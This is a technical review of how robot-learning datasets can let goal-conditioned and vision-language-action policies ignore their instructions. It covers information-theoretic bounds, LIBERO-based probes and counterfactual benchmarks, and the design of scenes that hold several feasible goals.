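# Designing datasets and scenes so that agents must use their goal input

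## When a dataset makes the goal input redundant

A goal-conditioned policy is a control rule for an agent that can do more than one job. It chooses an action (A), such as a small movement of a robot's gripper, based on two inputs. The observation (O) is everything the agent senses, mainly camera images and the state of its own joints. The goal input (G) specifies the job and can be a written instruction, a picture of the desired result or a target state. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) writes the policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the current state s and the goal g, and cites work on the problem from as early as 1993.

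One network can serve for many tasks if a person can switch between them by changing the instruction, but training does not guarantee this. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest of drawers, for which the most likely task is "open the drawer". If every chest of drawers in the training data comes with that instruction, a network can fit the data perfectly by opening drawers whenever it sees them. It may well then open the drawer even when someone asks it to put a cup on top.

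Researchers have tried many ways of building datasets that prevent agents from succeeding by ignoring the goal. Some put several feasible goals in each scene, some change the goal partway through an episode, and others relabel old recordings with new goals. All of these methods aim to increase how much information the goal adds to the observation.

### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the recent evidence comes from robots that learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while a computer records what the cameras see and what the robot does at each moment. Training then adjusts a network to give high probability to the recorded actions. Each recording has a label, typically one sentence for the whole demonstration, which becomes the goal input.

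The networks are increasingly vision-language-action models (VLAs). Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define a VLA as a system that requires images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. This excludes systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. RT-1, an early example, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on internet data to relate images and text, and performed much better in unfamiliar surroundings. That design became the standard. OpenVLA is an open-source model with the same design, and later models such as π0 and π0.5 added a separate module, the action expert, that produces smooth continuous motion.

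A network that could already read English before it was trained to control a robot arm can still learn to ignore its instructions. The training objective does not prevent this, as a short calculation shows.

### What the goal can add, in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among k equally likely options has log₂ k bits. The goal entropy given the observation, H(G|O), is how uncertain the goal is when only the observation is known. The goal information, I(A;G|O), is how many bits the goal adds about the correct action beyond what the observation provides.

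The usual imitation loss charges a policy −log₂ of the probability it gave to the demonstrated action. The lowest average loss open to a policy that receives both inputs is H(A|O,G), the uncertainty about the action that remains given observation and goal. A goal-blind policy, one that receives only the observation, can get no lower than H(A|O). The difference is the goal information:

H(A|O) − H(A|O,G) = I(A;G|O)

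The same quantity also equals H(G|O) − H(G|O,A), the amount by which seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the goal. Since H(G|O,A) cannot be negative,

0 ≤ I(A;G|O) ≤ H(G|O).

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, apply this to VLAs. If the goal entropy is at most a small ε, the best vision-only policy has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy with instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use the same inequality and call near-zero goal entropy "information collapse". Glossop and colleagues instead use a lower bound on the goal information to motivate their counterfactual instructions. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) gives a reason to use logarithmic loss. It starts from the requirement that merely processing data must not make extra information look more useful, and proves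 that conditional mutual information is then the only possible measure of the extra information's benefit, up to a constant factor.

The table shows three versions of the training data for one scene, where the expert always makes the same first move for a given goal. All figures are in bits.

| Training data for the scene | Goal entropy | Best loss without the goal | Best loss with the goal | Goal information |
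|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four equally common goals, four different first moves | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Four equally common goals, two needing "left" and two needing "right" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a scene allows only one task, a policy can choose the right action without reading the instruction. If there are four equally likely goals and each needs a different move, a policy that ignores the goal does best by giving each move a probability of one quarter, for a loss of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits every time. When two goals need "left" and two need "right", it gives each direction a probability of one half, and the loss falls to 1 bit. The goal entropy is still 2 bits, but one of those bits doesn't affect the first move, since an onlooker who sees the arm go left still can't tell which of the two left-hand goals it is after. Counting the goals in a scene therefore overstates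 how much the policy needs its goal input whenever several goals call for the same action. If all four goals began with the same upward lift, the goal would provide no information about that move.

At exactly zero, the expert's actions have the same distribution whatever the goal. No loss computed from those actions can then favour a policy that uses the goal, except through chance patterns in a small dataset.

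The bound shows that a policy that reads its instructions and one that ignores them have nearly the same training loss. It doesn't show which of the two training will produce, so it doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the shortcut causes the trained model to become a vision-only policy.

### The same argument with rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts, without demonstrations to copy. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard objective for the goal-conditioned case:

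J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, g, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ when the goal is g, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. E averages over goals, starting states and the policy's choices.

Suppose the observation shows the full state, and each observation has one action that is best for every goal that occurs with it. A goal-blind policy that always takes this action acts optimally at every step, so it collects as much reward as the best goal-conditioned policy. The rewards therefore give the agent no incentive to read the goal. For example, an agent in a corridor with a single way forward should keep walking, whichever room it has to reach. A goal-blind policy starts to lose reward only at a fork where different goals need different turns.

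The objective as written samples goals and starting states from separate distributions, so the agent cannot infer the goal from the starting state. If a designer gives each maze its own fixed exit, the two are no longer independent, and the agent can infer the goal from the layout, as it could from the chest of drawers.

Rewards can leave the goal input redundant where demonstrations would not. Suppose a demonstrator reaches round the left side of a box for the milk and round the right side for the ketchup, although either side would work for both. The goal then predicts the demonstrator's movement, so an imitating policy can lower its loss by using the goal. A reinforcement learner gets the same reward on either side, so using the goal to choose a side doesn't increase its reward.

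### Three kinds of redundancy

The starting scene often reveals the goal. Lian and colleagues attribute this to data collection in which an operator sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times, so that when a bottle is on the table, the instruction is almost always "pick up the bottle". They trained a VLA with its instructions masked and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. It succeeded in about 45% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions.

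Even when the opening scene leaves the goal open, the state soon reveals it. Once the arm is halfway to the milk, for example, the goal is clear. Xu and colleagues point out that a demonstration contains many frames but only one instruction, and that demonstrations with different instructions rarely share similar-looking frames. Suppose a scene has four equally common goals and each demonstration lasts 200 frames, of which only the first 10 leave the target open. Goal entropy is 2 bits in those 10 frames and zero afterwards, so it averages 0.1 bits per frame. A policy that ignores the goal can therefore come within 0.1 bits per frame of the best possible loss and still fetch the wrong object three times out of four. A policy can also use its goal in the opening frames to pick the right object without learning to respond to a new instruction once the arm is moving.

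A small gap in training loss is therefore weak evidence that the instructions don't matter. Lian and colleagues trained models with and without instructions on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings. The model without instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, and the model with them reached 0.08. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the training footage for both models, the one without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials.

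In the remaining kind of redundancy, the observation adds little because the goal alone determines the movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, observe that in common fine-tuning data all the demonstrations for one instruction follow much the same path. A policy can then take the instruction shortcut, using the sentence to look up a memorised movement with little regard for where the objects now are. The relevant quantity is I(A;O|G), the information the observation adds about the action once the policy has the goal. Raising H(G|O) does not fix this problem.

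### LIBERO, a benchmark with one ambiguous suite

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built its 130 tabletop manipulation tasks for a robot arm, originally to study how a robot can keep learning new tasks without losing old ones. Each task has a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human operators recorded by remote control. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

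In LIBERO-Spatial the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies one by its position. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up. *TGRPO* (2025) lists instructions from it such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with ketchup, butter or alphabet soup replacing the milk in other tasks. LIBERO-Long consists of ten longer tasks with varied objects and skills. In LIBERO-Goal all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, and only the required outcome differs, such as a bowl ending up in the drawer or on the stove.

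Only LIBERO-Goal uses the same scene for all ten of its tasks. Its goal entropy at the start of an episode is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. In the other three suites, the layout almost fully identifies the task. Lian and colleagues trained one policy on all four suites with instructions and another without them, and their results closely match this division.

| Suite | What differs between tasks | Success with instructions | Success without |
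|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | Which object to pick up | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | Objects and skills, over longer tasks | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | The outcome required in one shared scene | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The 9.8% is about what a policy would score by carrying out one of the ten tasks regardless of which one the tester wanted. On Object, the goal-blind policy did slightly better than the policy that was given the goal.

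Goal entropy is a property of the dataset, and the number of things a robot could do in a scene doesn't determine it. Chen and colleagues found that in 50 of the 90 ordered pairs formed by the ten Object tasks, the target of one task is also present in the scene of the other. A robot in those scenes could fetch the other task's target, but the demonstrations for a given layout never show this, so the entropy stays near zero.

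Estimating H(G|O) from a trained model is harder than counting tasks. Lian and colleagues had models predict the LIBERO-Goal instructions from the images and used the prediction error to estimate H(G|O). Their baseline scored 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and their own method scored 9.47. They interpreted the higher score as evidence that their method preserves the ambiguity of the scene. But with ten equally common instructions, the entropy of a whole instruction is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so both scores mostly measure how badly the models predict instructions.

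Results on LIBERO also suggest that redundancy does not always force a policy to ignore its goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports how three models performed on the Object suite when researchers replaced the instruction with a null prompt. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned descendant of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 96.0% of trials. π0.5 fell from 91.0% to 31.6%, and SmolVLA, a smaller model, fell from 89.2% to zero. Some of that drop may have occurred because a null prompt is unusual, so it does not prove that a model understood the real instruction. Still, the three models came to depend on the same redundant instructions to very different degrees.

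Ordinary LIBERO scores cannot show whether a policy reads its instructions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *APT* that the benchmark trains and tests on the same tasks, objects and instruction templates, so a policy that recognises the layout can score nearly as well as one that reads the instruction. Even when both the image and the instruction are informative, a network may favour the easier cue. In *LA4VLA* (2026), when a substituted image conflicted with the instruction, a policy that had seemed to follow its instructions moved towards the side the image suggested.

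## How to test whether a policy uses its goal

A policy can score highly on LIBERO-Object whether or not it uses its instructions. To find out whether it does, researchers either remove the goal or change one input while keeping the other fixed, then watch what the robot does. There are four main ways to do this.

| Test | What the tester does | Result that suggests a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-blind training | Trains a separate policy without the goal input | The separate policy succeeds nearly as often |
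| Blanking | Removes the goal from a finished policy at test time | Success barely falls |
| Goal change | Gives a different goal in the same scene | The robot carries out the old task |
| Object move | Moves the objects and keeps the goal | The robot reaches for the old place |

Moving the objects can expose the instruction shortcut. The other three tests look for the scene shortcut.

### Training a policy without the goal

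This test comes from language research. In natural language inference, a program judges whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how classifiers trained on the hypothesis alone still beat chance, which meant that the hypotheses in the datasets contained clues to the answer.

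Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, applied the method to agents that move through simulated buildings. They retrained published models with either the images or the language replaced by zeros. In one task, the agent had to walk to the object that a question was about. Agents stopped an average of 4.11 metres from the object without the question and 4.17 metres with it. In another task, the agent was told to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. In familiar rooms, the full model succeeded in 77.7% of trials, and the model without the instruction succeeded in 35.6%. An agent that always found one of the three objects, but ignored which one was requested, would succeed in about 33%.

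If a goal-blind policy succeeds, the scenes contain enough cues to do the task, but a policy that also receives the goal may or may not rely on those cues.

A goal-blind policy's failure is not conclusive either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows, on synthetic and real datasets, that a partial-input baseline can miss trivial patterns that are visible only in the full input. Similarly, a goal-blind policy mostly fails on LIBERO-Goal, but a policy that receives the instructions could still pass by using the ten sentences as labels for ten memorised movements.

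### Removing the goal at test time

Blanking the goal input tests the policy that people will use. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the official LIBERO versions of three VLAs with and without instructions.

| Model | Average with instructions | Average without | Spatial without | Object without | Goal without | Long without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
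| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT doesn't need instructions for the Object suite. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already found this by leaving the instruction blank. The paper also reported that the model's success fell significantly only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where success on Goal fell to 10.0%.

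Low scores are harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar blank instruction may itself disrupt the policy. π0 scored 15.6% on Long with a blank instruction, but when Fang and colleagues gave it instructions for different tasks in Long scenes, it completed the original task in 63.1% of trials. The two sets of trials don't match exactly, but the large gap suggests that the blank instruction disrupted a policy that could otherwise have worked from the scene. The low score is therefore weak evidence that π0 depends heavily on language.

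How the goal is blanked out may also matter, since π0.5 did much better on Object here than with the null prompt in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

Unfamiliar text can lower a policy's success rate even when the full original instruction is still present and no information about the goal is lost. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) appended two neutral words, which named no object, direction or action, to the ordinary LIBERO-Object instructions. SmolVLA's success rate fell by 31.8 percentage points, and that of a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus fell by 76.0 points. With 32 neutral words, their success rates were 0.4% and zero, respectively.

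### Why paraphrases cannot settle the question

Another test is to reword the instruction and see whether the robot still succeeds. Fei and colleagues tried this on ten models as part of a wider robustness study. Success fell by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change, which also included new camera angles and lighting. Success fell by only 15.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT.

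Paraphrasing an instruction leaves the correct action unchanged, so a policy that ignores the instruction will behave the same way as one that correctly interprets the new wording. Unchanged behavior under paraphrasing is therefore not enough to show a good grasp of language.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, separated these cases with a wrong-instruction probe. They kept one task's scene and success condition but gave the policy the training instruction for another task in the same suite. If the robot still completes the original task, it didn't need the right instruction. The substituted instruction also appeared in training, which avoids the main problem with a blank one.

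| Policy | Suite | Success with correct instruction | Success on the same task with another task's instruction | Change after one paraphrase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | −1.6 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | +1.0 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | −15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | −10.4 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | −36.8 |

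On Object, paraphrasing barely affects OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5. In the probe, however, OpenVLA-OFT almost always fetches the usual object, whatever the instruction names, while π0.5 does so about a third of the time. The older OpenVLA scores worst on paraphrases, but its success depends most on the text.

Li and colleagues summarise the probe as a language share:

language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction

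On Object the share is 2% for OpenVLA-OFT, 67% for π0.5 and 99% for OpenVLA. These figures are upper bounds on how much of the success requires reading the instruction, because a wrong instruction may simply disrupt the policy. A tester can't tell from OpenVLA's 1.2% whether the arm went to the newly named object or to nothing at all, so they also have to record success on the new task.

### Changing the goal in a fixed scene

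On LIBERO-Goal, Ide and colleagues gave each episode the instruction of another task and recorded whether the model completed the requested task or the original one. Every model they tested completed the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never completed the original, so the goal input clearly controls what the robot does here. SmolVLA passed this test even though two neutral words cut its success on the same suite by 61.6 points.

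But the training data contain demonstrations of all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks in that one scene, so the result is weak evidence of how a policy handles feasible goals that nobody has demonstrated there. Fei and colleagues tested some goals of this kind. For example, in a scene where the training task was to pick up the alphabet soup, they asked for the tomato sauce instead and changed the success condition to match. The success rate dropped nearly to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

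When a policy fails a goal-change test, it may not be using the new instruction, or it may lack the skill to follow it. If the robot smoothly completes the old task, it is much more likely that the policy isn't using the new instruction. The test therefore needs separate scores for the new task and the old one. Even then, testers usually give the new instruction before the arm moves, so the result doesn't show whether the policy can switch tasks partway through an episode.

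### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test this systematically. It uses counterfactual instructions, meaning instructions that are feasible in a LIBERO scene but differ from those demonstrated there. The benchmark has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks whose targets were only background objects in the original scenes.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that name a different object from the training task.
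- CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. "OOD" stands for out of distribution.

The researchers ran 50 trials of each task and measured grounding and success rates. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, whether or not it finishes the task. The success rate is the share in which it completes the task. They computed each rate twice, once for the task in the instruction ("faithful") and once for the original training task ("biased"). The gripper can touch both tasks' target objects in one trial, so the two grounding rates can add up to more than 100%.

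| Model | Faithful grounding | Biased grounding | Faithful success | Biased success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

These figures are averages over the four suites. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in about one of every 250 trials and the old task in nearly four of every five. It could complete a task in these scenes, but the instruction almost never determined which one. π0.5 did better, though it still completed the old task more than four times as often as the instructed one.

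Results differ widely between suites, which is not visible in the averages. π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial trials but in only 6.0% of CF-Object trials. It completed 34.4% of the CF-Spatial tasks, so in about half of the trials where it touched the right object, it failed at handling it. X-VLA completed 47.6% of the new tasks on CF-Long and none on CF-Object.

An instruction can also have only a partial effect. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 grasped across 50 trials on pick-and-place tasks from CF-Spatial. With the training instruction, its grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With no instruction, most were still around that object. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread over both the usual object and the new one, so the instruction often wasn't enough to override the trained behavior.

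#### Taking the usual object away

If the object from the training task draws the robot away from the new target, removing that object should help. Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the counterfactual instructions.

| Model | Grounding, object present | Grounding, object removed | Success, object present | Success, object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
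| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the usual object doubled the average success rate, but it was still only 40%. The policies could do at least some of the tasks they had failed, and the usual object had been interfering. But this doesn't prove that they read the instruction more carefully once the object was gone. With one fewer object on the table, a policy that reaches for whatever is left will pick the right one more often. Removing an object also makes the scene less familiar, which could weaken the memorised response.

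#### On a real robot

The same behaviors appeared on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each of two alternative tasks. They then ran ten trials per instruction.

One scene had three identical white cups, and most of the training was on the middle one. The robot reached for the middle cup in eight of the ten trials when asked for the left cup, and in seven when asked for the right. All three cups need the same grasp, so poor grasping probably doesn't explain the errors. The robot did much better with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, reaching for the Coke only once in 20 trials when asked for one of the others.

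Another scene involved putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot added the banana anyway in eight of ten trials. A test that checked only whether the apple had reached the tray would have missed this.

Adding one or two demonstrations per task improved π0.5's performance on four of the neglected tasks. The researchers ran ten trials of each task at each number of demonstrations. π0.5 succeeded in three of the 40 trials with no demonstrations, eight with one per task, and 22 with two. These are small samples, and the gains were uneven. Successes on "put the cup in the basket" rose from zero to eight out of ten, while those on "pick up the cup on the right" rose from zero to three and then fell to two.

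Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, changes inference rather than the data. It compares the actions predicted with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. This raised π0.5's average success rate on LIBERO-CF's new tasks from 13.2% to as much as 21.7%.

### Recording which object the robot lifts

In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same failure in a different way. They first found that on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 92.0% of episodes when they reworded the instruction but only 25.1% when they changed the target. A paraphrase test alone would have missed this gap.

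They then ran pairs of episodes in the same scenes, one with an instruction naming a new target and one with an empty instruction, and recorded which object the robot lifted, with 50 episodes per condition. Their Same-Lift Rate is the share of pairs in which the robot lifts the same object first in both episodes. Requiring a lift is stricter than LIBERO-CF's grounding rate, since a gripper can brush against an object by accident, but the robot doesn't have to finish the task.

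When the instruction on Object scenes was changed to name a different object, OpenVLA-OFT never lifted that object. It lifted the original target in 94.0% of episodes, compared with 90.0% when the instruction was empty, and its Same-Lift Rate was 96.0%. Naming a different object therefore had almost the same effect as giving no instruction. The Same-Lift Rate was 90.0% for π0.5 on the Long suite and 86.0% for π0 on a simulated two-armed robot.

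High agreement is strong evidence that the new instruction had little effect on the choice of object. Low agreement is weaker evidence that the instruction mattered, because the empty instruction might have confused the policy. Separate lifting rates for the new and original targets help determine whether it did. In another set of 200 episodes with changed targets, π0.5 lifted the new target in 33.0% and the original in 40.0%, so its instructions sometimes redirected it.

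Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the policies could grasp the new objects. A controller with access to the true object positions moved π0.5's gripper above the correct target before the policy took over. This raised the share of episodes in which the policy lifted the new target from 40.0% to 91.5%. The policy could therefore usually grasp the new objects, and most of its failures came from moving to the wrong place. However, starting above the target also made the task easier to infer, because there was little else nearby to pick up.

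### Moving the objects under a fixed goal

A policy can pass a goal-change test by memorising a separate movement for each instruction. The tester can detect this by keeping the instruction the same and moving the object.

It is hard to tell from standard LIBERO scores whether a policy uses its goal. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten Object tasks, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 test episodes. In the other four, it moves by at most 1.9 cm. They shifted the targets by 4 to 12 cm and changed nothing else. To exclude positions that are simply hard to reach, they kept only those where a separate policy, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time.

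X-VLA and π0.5 scored 97.8% and 98.2% on the standard positions. On the shifted positions, X-VLA fell to 22.1% and π0.5 to 89.5%. In one task, moving the target by 8 cm cut X-VLA's success rate from 100% to 0%.

A policy can score poorly because it updates its camera image too rarely, not only because it has memorised a place. VLAs usually predict a run of actions and carry out many of them before using a new image. π0.5 scored 89.5% with a new image after every ten actions, but only 40.2% on the same shifted positions at its default of 50. X-VLA scored about 22% at both ten actions and its default of 30, so more frequent images didn't help it.

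A high success rate doesn't show that a policy uses its goal. If the soup is always the target in a given scene, a policy that ignores its goal but can find the soup will pass wherever the tester puts it. Small shifts in object position are also a fairly easy test. π0.5 succeeded in only 22.2% of LIBERO-PRO's position tests, which include swapping the places of objects.

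## Several feasible goals in each scene

In the tests described so far, policies usually followed a changed instruction in the LIBERO-Goal scene, where the demonstrations show ten tasks, but mostly failed to do so in layouts where the demonstrations show only one. Lian and colleagues recommend that people who collect robot data record several tasks in every layout. They call this "a long-term and fundamental solution", though they note that re-recording the existing datasets would be expensive.

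### Building the scenes

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, added new tasks to existing LIBERO layouts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, generated new simulated scenes with several plausible targets in each. Put together, their methods give a four-step procedure:

1. List what the robot could do in the layout: which objects it can grasp, which places it can reach, and which other actions are available, such as opening a drawer. If there are two identical bowls, find a description that fits only one of them, such as "the bowl next to the plate".
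2. Form every combination that makes physical sense and write an instruction for each. Suppose a table holds two bowls, a ramekin and a box of cookies, and the robot can put things on a plate, a stove or a cabinet. Four objects and three places give 12 tasks, and opening each of the cabinet's three drawers adds three more.
3. Check each task. Hou and Zhao kept a task only if the robot could grasp the object and reach the destination, and if the simulator could detect success. Zhao and colleagues also make sure that exactly one object fits the instruction.
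4. Record demonstrations of several tasks from the same starting states. Hou and Zhao used scripts that moved the arm through fixed waypoints, and they recorded about 150 demonstrations for each of 16 new tasks.

Having several feasible goals in a scene raises the goal entropy only if demonstrations of more than one of them are recorded there. The starting states have to match across goals because a network can pick up small differences between them. If an operator always nudges the plate to the left before a stove task, the network can infer the task from the plate's position. Choosing tasks that need different first moves also helps.

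For an episode with a set of plausible goals 𝒢 and a requested goal g*, Zhao and colleagues require that |𝒢| ≥ 2, g* is in 𝒢, and only g* matches the instruction. This is enough for a test scene, but the rule concerns which goals are possible, not which ones the demonstrations show. A training set therefore also needs targets that can't be predicted from the layout. Designers can achieve this by repeating one layout with different goals, or by drawing many random layouts and choosing the target at random in each.

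### The 1/k ceiling

Suppose k tasks share the same starting states, a tester requests each task equally often, and no episode can complete more than one of them. A goal-blind policy behaves the same way whichever task the tester requests. Let qᵢ be the probability that it completes task i. Its success rate is then

(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k ≤ 1/k,

because the probabilities cannot add up to more than one. With four tasks, the best possible score is 25%. A policy can reach it by always doing the same task or by picking one at random, as long as it completes something every time.

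Hou and Zhao cite this ceiling as the reason their benchmark forces a policy to use language. Several things can break it:

- **Unequal weights.** If 70% of the requests are for one task, a policy that always does that task scores 70%.
- **Compatible tasks.** A robot that puts both an apple and a banana on a tray passes the test for either one. If it completes m tasks per episode on average, the ceiling rises to m/k. A task whose success condition is already true at the start has the same effect.
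- **Revealing starting states.** If the layout differs slightly between tasks, a policy can switch tasks without reading the goal. The ceiling is then the success rate of the best possible guess at the goal from the observation alone.
- **Few test episodes.** The ceiling applies to the true success rate, and a measured rate can exceed it by luck. A policy with a true rate of 20% will succeed at least 14 times in 50 episodes about one time in nine.

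Conversely, if tasks are mutually exclusive and a goal-blind policy succeeds in 90% of episodes, someone who saw only the starting scenes could guess the task correctly at least 90% of the time.

### Testing the ceiling with goal-blind policies

Lian and colleagues directly tested whether LIBERO requires goal input by using a goal-blind policy. Such a policy can reach a success rate of up to 100% on a suite where every task has its own layout. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Long's ten tasks use only nine scenes, with two tasks sharing one. If those two are mutually exclusive, a goal-blind policy can reach at most 90%.

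| Suite | Layouts for the ten tasks | Goal-blind ceiling | Measured goal-blind success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Object | 10 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Long | 9 | 90% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 1 | 10% | 9.8% |

The policy came close to the ceiling in all four suites. On Goal, it succeeded in 49 of 500 trials, just under one in ten.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a very different network, which has only 48.9 million parameters and no pretrained vision-language model. Removing the language input cut its success rate on Goal from 95.8% to 9.2%, while success on the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points. They also trained part of the network to identify the task. Without language, it identified the right Goal task from the first frame only 8.6% of the time. Each Goal task has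 its own set of 50 starting states, so small differences between the sets could have revealed the task, but this network did not use them to identify it.

The same researchers also ran tests on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. Its scenes identify the task almost perfectly, so the ceiling on success without language is close to 100%. Removing language raised the success rate slightly, from 75.8% to 78.5% in the standard scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in scenes with randomised appearance. They trained each version only once, so the gain could be noise.

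Policies trained with instructions also succeed in only about one in ten episodes on Goal when the text is meaningless. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, gave random sentences to two VLAs and two world-action models, which are robot policies that also learn to predict future video. Success rates were 4.0% to 12.0% on Goal and 49.2% to 87.0% on Object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that OpenVLA-OFT, given gibberish or no text in the Goal scene, defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. It completed the requested task in 10% to 13% of episodes, when the request happened to match the default.

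#### RoboCasa, BridgeData and Fractal

Lian and colleagues' other goal-blind runs are weaker evidence about the ceiling. On RoboCasa, the goal-blind policy (44.6%) and the policy with language (47.8%) both scored low, so the robot's skill was probably a bigger limit than its knowledge of the task.

The gap also varied between groups of tasks. On six tasks that end with closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave, the goal-blind policy did slightly better, at 54.0% against 50.3%. On four tasks that start with an object on a plate, it did much worse, at 42.0% against 58.5%. The task may be harder to infer from those scenes. But results on single tasks differed by more than 20 points in both directions, so some of the difference between groups is probably due to variation between training runs.

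The action losses on BridgeData V2 and Fractal (0.13 without language, 0.08 with it) can't be compared with a ceiling on completed tasks. The goal-blind model's near-zero success in SimplerEnv doesn't test that ceiling either. The four tasks there involve different objects, such as a carrot and a plate or an eggplant and a basket, so a goal-blind policy could in principle do all four. The failure shows that the model performed badly on unfamiliar images, but not that several goals were competing in one scene, though Lian and colleagues treat it as key evidence of a vision shortcut.

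#### Four vegetables on a real robot

A smaller experiment by the same team tests this practice more directly. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in one real scene, then asked the robot to put a named vegetable in a basket. If all four were within reach in every trial, a goal-blind policy could succeed at most 25% of the time. An ordinary VLA succeeded in 71 of 120 trials (59.2%), so standard training on this data was enough for it to use the instruction. LangForce, the team's own method, succeeded in 97 (80.8%). It adds a loss term that rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does.

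### LangGap: new tasks in old layouts

LangGap tests what happens when a scene allows several tasks but the training data include only some of them. Hou and Zhao designed 59 new tasks for LIBERO layouts: 28 in Spatial, 22 in Object and 9 in Goal. With the 40 original tasks from the four suites, the total is 99. Each new task starts from exactly the same scene as an original task.

Over 20 episodes per task, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes with the original instructions and 21.4% with the new ones.

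| What the new instruction changes | New tasks | Episodes | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 760 | 29.3% |
| The destination | 13 | 260 | 0% |
| Which of two identical bowls to move | 5 | 100 | 11.0% |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 60 | 31.7% |

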